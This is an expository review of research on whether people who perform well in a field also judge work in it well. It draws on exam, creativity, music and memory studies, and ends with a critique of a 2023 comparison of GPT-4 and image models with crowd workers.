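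Because the packet was assigned at random, this is good evidence that instruction improved judgement. It is weaker evidence that getting better at *producing* answers improved it. The students did not attempt new puzzles after training, so the study did not measure whether they had become better at solving them. The packet taught a method for both solving puzzles and checking solutions. In a subject like this one, the two skills may go together because they draw on the same knowledge, without either causing the other.

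The study also found a strong correlation that deserves less trust. Among the 70 untrained students, the standardised coefficient linking puzzle scores to accuracy in marking their own answers was 0.75. But if every student had marked all ten of their own answers as right, their marking accuracy would have equalled their puzzle score, and the correlation would have been a perfect 1 even if nobody could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Asking everyone to judge the same set of other people's answers avoids this problem, because the judges' own scores no longer determine how many of the answers are right.

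### The same exam questions with and without options

Exams allow a more direct comparison between producing an answer and recognising the right one, because an examiner can ask the same question with or without a list of options. Earlier researchers often gave the same students each question in both forms, so the first attempt could have helped with the second. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by assigning the formats at random.

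They started with 100 professionally written multiple-choice questions on internal medicine. To make the short-answer versions, they removed the options and changed the wording slightly, for instance from "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" to "what is the most likely diagnosis". Over a year, every medical student who took a particular exam in the United States answered two of these questions in each format, and no student saw the same question twice. Because the exam usually counted towards grades or decided who passed, the students had good reason to try.

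Three physicians judged 29 of the questions too ambiguous to score fairly without answer options. On the other 71, students chose the right answer from the options 80% of the time and produced it without them 65% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points.

Lucky guessing explains little of that gap. If each question had five options, the standard correction for guessing would reduce the 80% to 75%, leaving a gap of 10 points. Mee and colleagues think this correction is too large, because few students seemed to guess blindly. Blind guesses should be spread evenly over the options, but on average only 1% of students chose the least popular wrong option, which suggests that only about 1% got the right answer by pure luck. The rest of the advantage presumably comes from recognising an answer they could not recall, or from ruling out some of the wrong options.

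The short answers also took longer, 105 seconds against 83. Mee and colleagues point out that a medical student doesn't need 22 seconds to type an answer of at most 60 characters, so the students probably spent some of the extra time thinking.

The level gap varied by question, and 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options. There was no clear sign that tempting wrong options caused this, since the most popular wrong option was not significantly more popular on those 13 questions than on the others. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because an average of only 176 students answered each short-answer question. Questions that were hard in one format tended to be hard in the other, with a correlation of 0.64.

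Mee and colleagues tested whether the same students did well on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They correlated success on each question with ability as measured by the rest of the exam, which was all multiple choice. The average correlation was 0.18 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.19 for the short-answer ones. Both are low because a single right-or-wrong answer is a weak measure of a student's ability. Although students got fewer short-answer questions right, skill at choosing answers predicted success on those questions about as well as it did on the multiple-choice ones.

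This is good but indirect evidence that students who produce good answers also tend to recognise them. No student answered the same question in both formats, so we cannot tell from these data how often a student who could produce a particular diagnosis would also have picked it from a list. How well each question separated strong students from weak ones differed a good deal between formats, with a correlation of only 0.17, although small samples would also lower that figure. Removing the 29 ambiguous questions probably made the formats look more alike, because it excluded cases where the options helped by showing what kind of answer the examiner wanted.

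When the same people take tests in both formats, researchers can correlate their total scores. Mee and colleagues report that earlier medical studies found high correlations. The highest correlation to expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A test's reliability is roughly how closely its scores would match those on an equivalent test. In one of the medical studies, the reliabilities were 0.69 for multiple choice and 0.73 for short answers. Even if both formats had measured the same ability, the scores would have correlated at only about 0.71, so a raw correlation of 0.7 can mean that the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated.

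Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, examined whether a test's format changes what it measures. They gave 199 eighth-grade students matched tests of mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension in open and multiple-choice formats. They found little sign of such a change in mathematics, but weak evidence that the open verbal comprehension questions measured something different from the multiple-choice ones.

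University economics gives a clearer exception. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* used several years of results from introductory classes and concluded that they do not. The study isolated the part of each student's written score that the multiple-choice answers could not explain. Students who did better on that part also tended to do better on a later exam in the same course and in their other courses, which would not have happened if it were random error. Producing answers therefore drew on something that choosing them did not measure, though this doesn't show how large it is.

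In exams, the ability to produce an answer is most closely linked to the ability to recognise one when open-ended and multiple-choice questions test the same knowledge. A medical student who can name a disease knows enough to recognise its name on a list. Written economics answers may also require skills such as building an argument, which multiple-choice questions can test only in part.

### Skilled performers as judges

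In many fields, people often ask experts who perform for a living to judge as well. For their humour study, Kruger and Dunning asked professional comedians to rate 30 jokes from 1 to 11, and eight replied. They then had 65 students rate the same jokes and scored each student by how closely their ratings matched the comedians'.

This design assumes that people who are good at being funny also know what is funny, so it can't test that assumption. The comedians' ratings give some reason for caution. One comedian's ratings did not correlate positively with the others', and Kruger and Dunning left them out. The original panel of eight had a reliability of 0.72, but averaging over eight people hides a lot of disagreement. That reliability implies that the ratings of any two comedians correlated at only about 0.24 on average. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than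 poor judgement, since there is no correct rating for a joke.

Research on experts in fields with clearer standards supports the link. Kruger and Dunning cite a study of boys' tennis in which novices were less likely than experts to judge correctly whether an attempted play had succeeded. In physics, novices were less accurate than experts at judging how difficult a problem was. In chess, they were worse at predicting how many times they would need to see a position before they could reproduce it, which is a judgment about their own memory. The tennis result is the most relevant here because it concerns the quality of a performance.

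Comparisons between experts and novices can't show that practice at performing improves judgement, because expert players have also watched more matches, had more coaching and learned more of the theory. Good judgement may also help players become experts, since a player who can tell which of her shots went wrong, and why, can correct them and improve faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare players with spectators who had watched and studied the game as much, or train people in one skill and then test them on the other.

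Kruger and Dunning expect the link between performing well and judging well to be strongest where performance depends mostly on knowledge, as in grammar and logic. They make an exception for fields that also demand physical skill, since a basketball coach can understand the game very well without being able to dunk.

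## Can people judge what they cannot do, and do what they cannot judge?

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a person has one ability but lacks another that usually comes with it, as when a basketball coach can judge a dunk but can't dunk. The coach alone doesn't prove that the two abilities are separate, because dunking may just be harder. A player who dunked well but couldn't tell good dunks from bad ones would rule out that explanation. If both kinds of people exist, judging and performing must depend on at least partly different things.

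### Children understand more than they say

Almost everyone starts life understanding more words than they can say. *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* reports that 12 infants aged 13 to 16 months understood 42 words on average and said 9, according to their parents' checklists.

*Basic language comprehension and production in >100,000 young children* (Bornstein and Hendricks, 2011) used a household survey to compare understanding and speaking in 101,250 children aged two to nine from sixteen developing countries. Understanding was slightly ahead of speaking. The two correlated positively in each country, but the average correlation was only small to medium. It was somewhat larger among the 38,845 children under five. Both abilities levelled off at age five, which probably explains the difference, because children vary less once nearly all of them have the basics.

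The survey compared children of different ages and did not follow the same children over time. It therefore shows that children understand more words than they say, but not that each child understands a word before saying it. The infants' checklists make that order likely.

Understanding is also only a rough proxy for judging. A child who fetches a ball when asked has understood the word, perhaps with help from a pointing finger, but hasn't had to judge whether the speaker used it well.

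### Talking like an expert

Some adults know a great deal about a field they don't practise. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with those who do the work. Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics.

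Collins, Evans and their colleagues test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's proposal for testing machines. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise.

In one version, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and the judges had trouble picking them out. In another, people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, pretended to have it, and the judges usually caught them. Collins and Evans explain the difference by how much each group had heard others talk about the ability they were claiming. Colour-blind people have heard others discuss colours since childhood, but few of us hear much conversation about perfect pitch.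 Collins also answered questions about gravitational waves, and most of the physicists who read his answers couldn't tell them from a colleague's.

These games test talking, which isn't the same as judging. A colour-blind person may know that ripe tomatoes are red and still pick a green one. Interactional expertise should help most in judging written or spoken work, such as a research proposal. Collins and Evans argue that managers and peer reviewers often depend on this expertise, but the imitation game doesn't measure how good their decisions are.

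### Rating stories, poems and mousetraps

Studies of creative work test judgement more directly. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) compared several groups of raters with ten published writers in judging 205 short stories by college students. The groups included "quasi-experts", who had more experience of the field than novices but no recognised standing in it. All the raters scored each story's creativity from 1 to 10, using their own idea of creativity and without discussing the stories.

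| Raters | Number | Correlation with the writers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Students trained in creativity research | 12 | 0.91 |
| Working English teachers | 9 | 0.86 |
| Trainee primary-school teachers | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trainee English teachers | 10 | 0.77 |
| Novices (college students), all together | 106 | 0.72 |
| Novices, random groups of ten | 10 | 0.56 on average |

As with the comedians in the humour study, these group averages don't show how much individuals disagreed. The reliability of the ratings was 0.93 for the ten writers and 0.53 for a typical group of ten novices. These figures imply that two writers' ratings correlated at about 0.57 on average, and two novices' ratings at about 0.10.

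Most of the difference between small and large groups of novices comes from this noise. Dividing each correlation by the maximum that the two groups' reliabilities allow gives about 0.8 for ten novices and only slightly less for all 106. Novices as a group seem to judge the creativity of stories much as published writers do, but a single novice's ratings reflect that shared view poorly.

In earlier work on poetry that Kaufman and colleagues describe, however, more than 100 novices rated the creativity of poems, and their average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with those of expert poets and critics. Noise can't explain this, because the ratings were consistent within each group, with a reliability of 0.94 for the novices and 0.83 for the experts.

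Film reviews lie between these two cases. Professional critics' ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of a film website's users, but at only 0.43 with those of college students who had no particular experience with film.

Kaufman and colleagues suspected that judging engineering would take more expertise than judging stories. They asked 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students to rate pictures of mousetraps. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated with the professionals' at 0.52, and the psychology students' at 0.29. The two student groups' ratings correlated with each other at 0.96. But there were only five mousetraps, so the true correlation behind the 0.52 could be anything from strongly negative to nearly perfect, and the experiment provides little evidence about engineering.

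The story ratings are better evidence that people can judge what they can't do, but nobody tested how well the raters could write, and some of the teachers may have been good at it. Like the humour study, this one also depends on the assumption that professionals judge well. A study of children's musical compositions gives some reason to doubt that. The teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists, but the only professional composers on the panel did not agree among themselves, though there were just three of them.

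### Singing and hearing

In music, too, some people perceive well but perform poorly, and others do the reverse. *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance*, a review, describes an experiment by Pfordresher and Brown in which 79 people imitated short, unfamiliar melodies. Ten of them missed the notes by at least a semitone (the distance between neighbouring piano keys) and made the steps between notes too small. Yet they heard differences in pitch as accurately as the good singers did, so bad hearing could not explain their bad singing. *Moving to the Beat and Singing are Linked in Humans* mentions two people who perceived rhythm normally but could not move in time to a beat.

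Loui, Guenther and colleagues, in *Action–perception mismatch in tone-deafness* (2008), found the reverse. They played pairs of tones to tone-deaf people, who do normally on hearing tests but have great difficulty with musical pitch. After each pair, the listener hummed the two tones and then said whether the second was higher or lower than the first. Their spoken answers were no better than chance, but they hummed the second tone higher or lower correctly about as often as people with normal pitch perception.

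Loui and colleagues then measured the smallest difference that people could handle in each task, with three people in each group.

| | Humming the right direction | Saying the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tone-deaf | 12.3 Hz | 36.2 Hz |
| Normal | 2.5 Hz | 2.0 Hz |

The tones in the main experiment were around 500 Hz, where a semitone is about 30 Hz. The tone-deaf group needed a difference of more than a semitone to say which tone was higher, but less than half a semitone to hum the change correctly. All three tone-deaf people showed this gap between the tasks, and none of the others did.

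These tone-deaf people would still sound out of tune when singing, because the notes they hummed varied so much. Their humming threshold was about five times the normal one. The main experiment had only about a dozen participants, too few to establish that the two groups were equally good at humming the right direction. There is firmer evidence that the tone-deaf people's voices followed pitch differences they could not report. *Dissociation of tone merger and congenital amusia in Hong Kong Cantonese* reports a similar mismatch in speech. In Cantonese, the tone of a syllable can change a word's meaning, and tone-deaf speakers produced these tones largely correctly although they perceived them poorly.

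The result also depends on how the researchers asked for a judgement. A listener who hums a pitch change correctly must have registered its direction, even if she can't say whether the pitch rose or fell. Hu and Levy found a similar gap in language models. The probabilities the models assigned to text often reflected knowledge that was missing from their answers to questions.

### Recalling a word without recognising it

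People usually find it easier to recognise a word than to recall it, for the same reason that multiple-choice questions are usually easier than open ones. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973) that recall can be easier than recognition.

Participants studied pairs of loosely related words, such as "glue" and "chair", knowing that they would have to remember the second word, the target. Later they saw a word much more strongly linked to the target, such as "table", and wrote down whatever it brought to mind, which was often "chair". Tulving and Thomson then asked them to mark any of the words they had just written that came from the original list, and the participants missed most of the targets. But when they saw the first words of the original pairs again, such as "glue", they recalled many of the targets they had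 failed to recognise.

Tulving and Thomson explain this by the way people store memories. The participants had learned "chair" in connection with glue, so "glue" helped them remember it. Seeing "chair" itself on the page was a poor reminder because they were now thinking of it as something that goes with a table.

The experiment disproves the idea that anyone who can produce an answer can always recognise it. It is less informative about judging quality, because the participants only had to remember where they had seen a word. The recall test also supplied the original cue, while the recognition test did not, so the comparison is partly between a good cue and a bad one.

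### Skilled performers as judges and advisers

Competition organisers often choose judges for their skill as performers. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* (Billeter and Larson, 2017) found that this skill makes people more accurate at judging high-level competitions but less accurate at judging low-level ones.

They explain this with the theory of adaptation levels, which holds that people are best at distinguishing things close to what they are used to. Someone who comes indoors from bright sunshine can't make out the furniture in a dim room. In the same way, a concert pianist is used to playing that is close to ideal, and two beginners may both sound so far below it that she hardly notices which is better. An intermediate player, whose standard is closer to the beginners' level, hears the difference.

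Billeter and Larson also found that experts gave harsher ratings than intermediates or novices. Harshness alone would not make experts less accurate, because a judge who takes two points off every score still ranks the competitors correctly. But accuracy falls if the low scores also bunch together, as the theory predicts.

Skilled performers also don't necessarily give better advice. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In the main one, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds of a word game and then wrote advice for future players. Players had a minute to find as many words as possible on a board of letters. Another 2,085 people played the game, some after reading a randomly chosen adviser's tips. The advice helped, but the best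 players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A study with darts had similar results.

The best players thought their own advice was the best. Readers agreed, although they knew nothing about who had written it. The best players had made more suggestions, and readers assumed the longer lists were better.

Giving advice differs from judging because an adviser has to work out what makes a performance good, put it into words and choose what a beginner can use. Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled players may do the basics without thinking and so forget to mention them, or that they may be poor communicators. A player could therefore recognise good play and still give useless tips. The clearest failure of judgement in these studies was that advisers and readers both misjudged the advice.

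The finding also has limits. *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) notes that players given more time might have absorbed the longer lists and gained more from them. It also reports the researchers' distinction between advice on how to do something and advice on what to do. A successful investor who can't teach anyone to invest may still know which shares to buy, and choosing good shares is much closer to judging.

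### Judging oneself

Judging one's own work differs from judging other people's. People may want to think well of themselves, and because they know what they meant to say, they can miss that they didn't say it. They also tend to repeat the mistakes they made the first time. But they know things nobody else does, such as whether an answer was a guess.

An experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche and colleagues, 2016) isolated the effect of believing that an argument is one's own. Participants answered logic problems and justified their answers. Later, they assessed what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of the arguments was theirs. Of those who did not notice this, more than half rejected their own argument.

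Participants who took their own arguments for someone else's rejected them more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so hostility to strangers can't fully explain the rejections. Since the same people spotted the fault later, they can't have missed it the first time for lack of knowledge, which is the explanation Kruger and Dunning's account of poor self-judgement would suggest. However, the result excludes people who recognised their own arguments, and those who didn't may have been the ones who had thought about them least.

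Children seem to know little about how creative they are. For *The American Idol Effect* (2010), Kaufman, Evans and Baer asked 78 nine- to eleven-year-olds how creative and imaginative they were in science, writing, art and mathematics. Over the next few days, the children invented an animal, wrote a poem, made a collage and composed an equation, and five teachers rated the results. The children's self-ratings correlated with the teachers' ratings at −0.07 for science, −0.22 for writing, −0.08 for art and 0.07 for mathematics. None of these correlations differed significantly from zero, and with 78 children, a true correlation above about 0.3 would be unlikely to produce any of them.

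But the children rated themselves before they had made anything, so they were describing what they thought they were like rather than judging which of two poems was better. When people judge specific pieces of their own work, the results are more mixed. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues cite a study by Silvia in which people picked out the more creative of their own ideas reasonably well, and an analysis by Kozbelt that found Beethoven was a fairly accurate critic of his own music. In another study, by Priest, students' ratings of their own compositions did not predict the experts' ratings.

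#### Good learners and poor predictions

The largest body of evidence on self-judgement comes from memory experiments, in which people study a list and say how likely they are to remember each item. In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined 43 sets of results from 2,406 people. Those who remembered more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.05).

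The measure of prediction in these experiments compares every item that a person remembered with every item that she forgot. A pair is concordant if she gave the remembered item the better chance, and discordant if she gave it the worse one. Ties don't count. If N_c and N_d are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, the score is

G = (N_c − N_d) / (N_c + N_d).

A score of 1 means that her predictions put the items in the right order, and 0 means that they were no use.

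The score ignores whether someone's expectations are too high overall. Suppose two people each study 20 words and expect to remember 15. The first remembers only 6, all of them among the 15. He was far too confident, but he never remembered a word he expected to forget, so his score is 1. The second remembers 16 words, 13 that she expected to remember and 3 that she didn't. Her total is only one more than she predicted, but her score is (26 − 6) / (26 + 6), or about 0.63.

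Hu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. In one, 102 students tried to learn the meanings of 20 Swahili words. The quarter who learned least overestimated their recall by 42 percentage points, while the quarter who learned most underestimated theirs by 8 points. Yet better learners had lower G scores, with a correlation of −0.28. The correlation was −0.23 when they measured learning ability with a separate test of memory for paintings, and −0.27 in a larger experiment with 481 people. The good learners had lower G scores mainly because they remembered hard words that they had expected to forget.

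Earlier studies often found the opposite, that good learners predict better. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to multiple-choice tests. A weak learner may correctly predict that he won't remember a word but then guess it right from the options, which makes his prediction look wrong. Weak learners guess more, so the format makes them seem worse at predicting than they are. To avoid this, the combined analysis included only experiments in which people had to recall the answers.

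The negative link is real but small. Even in the new experiments, differences in learning ability explained at most about 8% of the differences in prediction. Over a whole course of study, the link may be positive. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* cites a meta-analysis in which students who better understood their own learning got better results, even after allowing for intelligence. Students who know which topics they haven't mastered can spend more time on them. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, everyone saw each Swahili word for ten seconds, so accurate predictions could not help anyone learn.

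These people were also predicting what they would remember, which is different from judging an answer. A student who underestimates her chance of remembering a translation may still be able to tell whether a translation is correct.

### Is the link a rule or a tendency?

People who perform well in a field also tend to judge well in it, but how strongly the two are linked depends on the field and on what people have to judge. The link is strongest where both draw on the same knowledge, as in diagnosing a disease. People can also acquire such knowledge without practising, by reading many stories or talking to many physicists, and can then judge work they may not be able to produce.

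The link between doing and judging weakens when either task makes an extra demand. Singing requires control of the voice, and saying which note is higher requires a spoken answer, so a person can fail at one and not the other. Experts' high standards make them worse at judging beginners, but not at judging other experts. Judging one's own work adds difficulties unrelated to skill, so a person's failure to see a flaw in her own argument is weak evidence that she would miss it in someone else's.

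The evidence for judging without doing is more direct than the evidence for doing without judging. Teachers rated real stories much as published writers did. Most of the cases of doing without judging involve something other than judging quality, such as naming the direction of a pitch, remembering where a word appeared or giving advice. Billeter and Larson did test skilled performers as judges of others' performances, and found that expertise helped at high-level competitions. None of these studies found people who perform well but can't recognise good work at their own level.

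Such cases may be rare because people who can't tell what went wrong seldom become good performers. A violinist without a good ear would probably stay imprecise, like the tone-deaf people who hummed. But a good ear isn't enough, as the poor singers with normal hearing show.

If good judgement helps people improve, the link between skill and judgement should be weaker where learners can improve without judging their own technique. A darts player sees at once where each dart lands and can adjust her throw without knowing what was wrong with it. This would fit the finding that the best darts players gave no better advice than the others. Feedback can also train judgement. *Expert Status and Performance* notes that experts' judgements have improved with experience in physics and weather forecasting, where feedback is immediate and unambiguous. A forecaster who predicts rain soon learns whether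 she was right, but a judge at a music competition may never learn whether she chose the right winner.

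## What did the 2023 comparison of people with GPT-4 and image models find?

The studies of people found nobody who performs well but can't recognise good work at their own level. In 2023, West and colleagues proposed that generative models often show something like this mismatch. They compared two language models and several image programs with crowd workers, and concluded that the models often produced answers as well as people or better, but were worse than people at choosing the right answer and at answering questions about an output.

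### The hypothesis

According to West and colleagues, people nearly always need a basic understanding of a field before they can produce expert work in it. Models learn by reproducing expert work directly, so they might acquire the ability to produce it without the understanding. West and colleagues call this the Generative AI Paradox and state it as a formula:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε.

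Here t is a task, g is a score for generation and u is a score for understanding. The formula means that if a person and a model generate equally well on a task, the person will understand it better by more than some margin, ε. Suppose both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, but the person picks the best summary from a list 95% of the time and the model 75%. The person's understanding score is 20 points higher, so the hypothesis holds for this task if ε is less than 20 points. West and colleagues want ε to be "reasonably large" but don't give it a value.

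The hypothesis can hold even if a model judges better than it generates. For example, a model that writes acceptable summaries 80% of the time and picks the best one 85% of the time fits the hypothesis, as long as people who write equally well pick the best one much more often.

West and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model generated at least as well as people but understood less, rather than matching people and models on generation. Where the model generated better than people, the researchers assumed that people who could match it would understand even more than those tested. This presumes that people who generate better also judge better, which is part of what they set out to show.

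The 2023 comparison measured understanding in two ways. Selective evaluation tests whether a model can pick the right answer from several options. A model that can write the name of Canada's capital, for example, should also be able to pick Ottawa from a list with Washington, Toronto and London. Interrogative evaluation tests whether a model can answer questions about what it has generated. For example, after writing a story about three people baking a cake, the model has to say whether one of them added the frosting before or after baking the cake.

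### The language experiment

Between July and September 2023, West and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 500 items from each of 13 existing datasets. Five datasets tested everyday common sense, three dialogue, two reading comprehension, two inference from one statement to another, and one news summarisation. Eleven already had multiple-choice options, and the researchers created wrong answer options for the other two.

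One item described a man called Austin who had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink. GPT-4 explained in its own words that he probably wanted to relax or escape his frustrations for a while. When given three options, it chose "Go to the bar", which only repeats what he did, over "Settle down".

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decided whether each generated answer was acceptable. West and colleagues selected 130 careful workers through a paid trial and used the majority opinion of three workers for each answer. Any two workers agreed 90% to 97% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because most answers got the same verdict. Two workers who each accepted 95% of answers at random would agree about 90% of the time.

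The workers also chose among the options, which gave people a discrimination score. For people's generation score, West and colleagues used the share of the datasets' reference answers that the workers found acceptable.

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model generated better than people but chose worse, as predicted. Both models did so on 7, so the pattern appeared in 17 of the 26 comparisons between a model and people. West and colleagues show the scores in charts and don't say how large a difference had to be to count. Two scores near 90%, each from 500 items, can differ by 3 or 4 points by chance alone, so chance may explain some of the 17 results.

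Workers who saw a model's answer next to the reference answer often preferred the model's, whether it came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tended to say it was longer, more elegant or more informative, while those who preferred the reference answer liked its brevity. These preferences aren't good evidence that the models generate better than people can, because in most of the datasets the reference answers are multiple-choice options. A person writing one of three options, such as "Settle down", isn't trying to write the best possible answer.

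### Who generated the human answers?

For the human answers, West and colleagues used reference answers that other people had written when building the datasets, often for a different purpose, instead of asking people to write new ones. The human score for generation therefore measures how acceptable those reference answers are, not how well a person would do on the task that GPT-4 received.

The difference is clearest for XSum, the set of news articles. Its reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC stories, which the standard version of the dataset removes from the articles. A reference summary can therefore contain facts that the remaining text doesn't support.

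In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether summaries were faithful to the article. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reference summaries in the XSum dataset averaged 0.37, while those of an OpenAI model older than GPT-4 averaged 0.97. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reference summaries don't represent how well people can summarise.

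Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles, half from XSum and half from a similar dataset. The freelancers' summaries averaged 0.93 for faithfulness, and the model's averaged 0.98 across both datasets. Because length may sway raters, Zhang and colleagues also compared summaries of about 50 words from the freelancers and the model. Raters preferred each about equally often. So a model can easily beat XSum's reference summaries without writing better summaries than a competent person. GPT-4 might have beaten the freelancers too, but West and colleagues' experiment can't show this.

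The mismatch is probably smaller for other datasets, where people wrote the reference answers as answers, but those people weren't the workers who chose among the options.

### One right option, many acceptable answers

The two halves of the language experiment also used different standards. A generated answer passed if the workers found it acceptable, but a choice counted as right only if it matched the dataset's answer key. This makes little difference for a factual question such as the capital of Canada, but questions about how people feel or what they will do next can have several reasonable answers.

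In one such question, Ash retakes a failed test and does well, and the reader has to say how Ash will feel. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". People who rated the options separately found "proud" the most plausible, but it isn't the answer in the key. A model would probably have passed if it wrote "proud" as its own answer, but it would have been marked wrong for choosing "proud" from the list.

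In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 questions each from SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, two datasets that West and colleagues had used. Five people rated the plausibility of each option without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions, the option rated most plausible wasn't the one in the answer key. Palta and colleagues inspected these questions and found that many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit.

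They also had people and GPT-4 answer the questions in the usual way. The table shows how often each matched the key.

| | GPT-4, SocialIQA | People, SocialIQA | GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | People, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 81.7% | 89.1% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Doubtful questions | 53.8% | 71.2% | 59.3% | 70.4% |
| Other questions | 89.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 92.6% |

Leaving out the doubtful questions reduces people's lead from 7.4 points to 4.5 on SocialIQA and from 3.1 points to 0.6 on CommonsenseQA. Much of the apparent gap in understanding therefore came from questions whose answer keys were doubtful. The samples are small, with only 28 doubtful questions per dataset. Palta and colleagues also used a later version of GPT-4 and showed it ten example questions first, so these figures aren't corrections to West and colleagues' scores.

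SocialIQA's makers set its answer key by a majority vote of five people. Other people are likely to share some of the voters' habits of interpretation, so they may match the key more often than a model would, even where the key's answer is dubious or another is just as good.

The design of another dataset, HellaSwag, gave people an advantage over models. Its questions describe the start of an event and ask which of four endings comes next. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used one language model to write wrong endings and kept those that another model, BERT, could not easily distinguish from real ones. Workers then flagged any wrong endings that seemed realistic, and the researchers replaced them. For questions based on video captions, this raised people's accuracy from 60% to 94%. Finally, the researchers kept the questions on which people agreed most. People scored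 95.6% on the finished dataset, compared with 47.3% for the best model.

A human lead on HellaSwag is partly a result of this selection. GPT-4 was far stronger than BERT, so it wouldn't necessarily misclassify the endings that BERT misclassified in 2019. But the selection still favoured people, because Zellers and colleagues had also removed questions that people found hard and kept hardly any on which people disagreed.

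The scoring gave people a further advantage. The human score on each language question was the majority choice of three workers, while the model's answer was a random draw from its probabilities. If three workers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real workers often make the same mistakes, so the gain is probably smaller. Still, a model that chose as well as the average worker could have scored several points lower.

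### A slope is not a link within people

West and colleagues also report that generation and discrimination are more tightly linked in people than in GPT-4. They plot each dataset as a point, with the generation score on one axis and the discrimination score on the other, and find a steeper upward slope for people. They don't give numbers for the slope or for how closely the points follow it. A similar chart comparing people with GPT-3.5 also shows a steeper slope for people.

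The slope indicates whether people choose better on the datasets where the reference answers are better. It can't show whether a person who writes good answers also recognises them, because the writers and the choosers were different people.

Even as a measure of coupling across tasks, the slope is flawed, because both human scores depend on the same reference answers. If a reference answer is bad, workers tend to call it unacceptable, which lowers people's score for generation, and to choose another option, which lowers their score for discrimination. Workers who never made a mistake would score 100% on both measures for a dataset whose reference answers were all good, and 90% on both for one in which a tenth were bad. The two datasets would lie on a steep line even though the workers judged equally well in both.

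Bad reference answers lower GPT-4's score for choosing but not its score for generating, which comes from workers' ratings of the answers it wrote. Differences in dataset quality would therefore produce a steeper slope for people even if generating and judging were no more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. Without the underlying scores, nobody can tell how much of the reported difference this explains.

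The chart also mixes two kinds of test. It uses scores on hard negatives for XSum and one of the dialogue datasets, and GPT-4 scored only 19% on the XSum hard negatives. The chart has 13 points, so one such outlier can greatly change the slope.

A better test would have the same people write and judge. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the freelance writers later rated summaries too. This writer paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more from the articles, in 57% of 100 pairs. That result is compatible with no preference at all, and preferring a different style isn't an error. But it illustrates why a dataset's reference answers can't replace writing by the people who judge them.

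### Drawing and choosing images

For the image experiment, West and colleagues gave Midjourney, an image generator, captions from four datasets. Midjourney made four images for each caption, and a caption counted as a success if the best of the four matched it. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which measure how well an image fits a text, then chose between a matching image and a wrong one. People did the same task.

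| Captions | Midjourney drawing | CLIP choosing | OpenCLIP choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 78.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

People chose the right image more often than CLIP and OpenCLIP on all four sets of captions. Almost all of this advantage came from pairs in which the wrong image nearly matched the caption. CLIP and OpenCLIP mostly scored higher at choosing images than Midjourney did at generating them, but correcting for guessing lowers CLIP's score on COCO to about 71%, well below Midjourney's.

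Allowing four attempts also raises Midjourney's score. If the images were independent and each had a 22% chance of matching the caption, at least one of the four would match 63% of the time, which is about Midjourney's score on DrawBench.

West and colleagues assumed, without asking anyone to draw, that an average person couldn't match the style of Midjourney's images and would therefore generate worse ones. They are right about style, but Midjourney's score depended on whether the image matched the caption. Someone who draws badly can still draw three recognisable fire hydrants, or put a sheep to the left of a lamp, so it isn't obvious that people would do worse on that measure.

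The experiment also used different systems for generating and judging, so it can't show that an image generator fails to recognise what it draws. In the first version of the paper, West and colleagues stated the hypothesis for a single model that both generates and understands, but the final version allows two different models.

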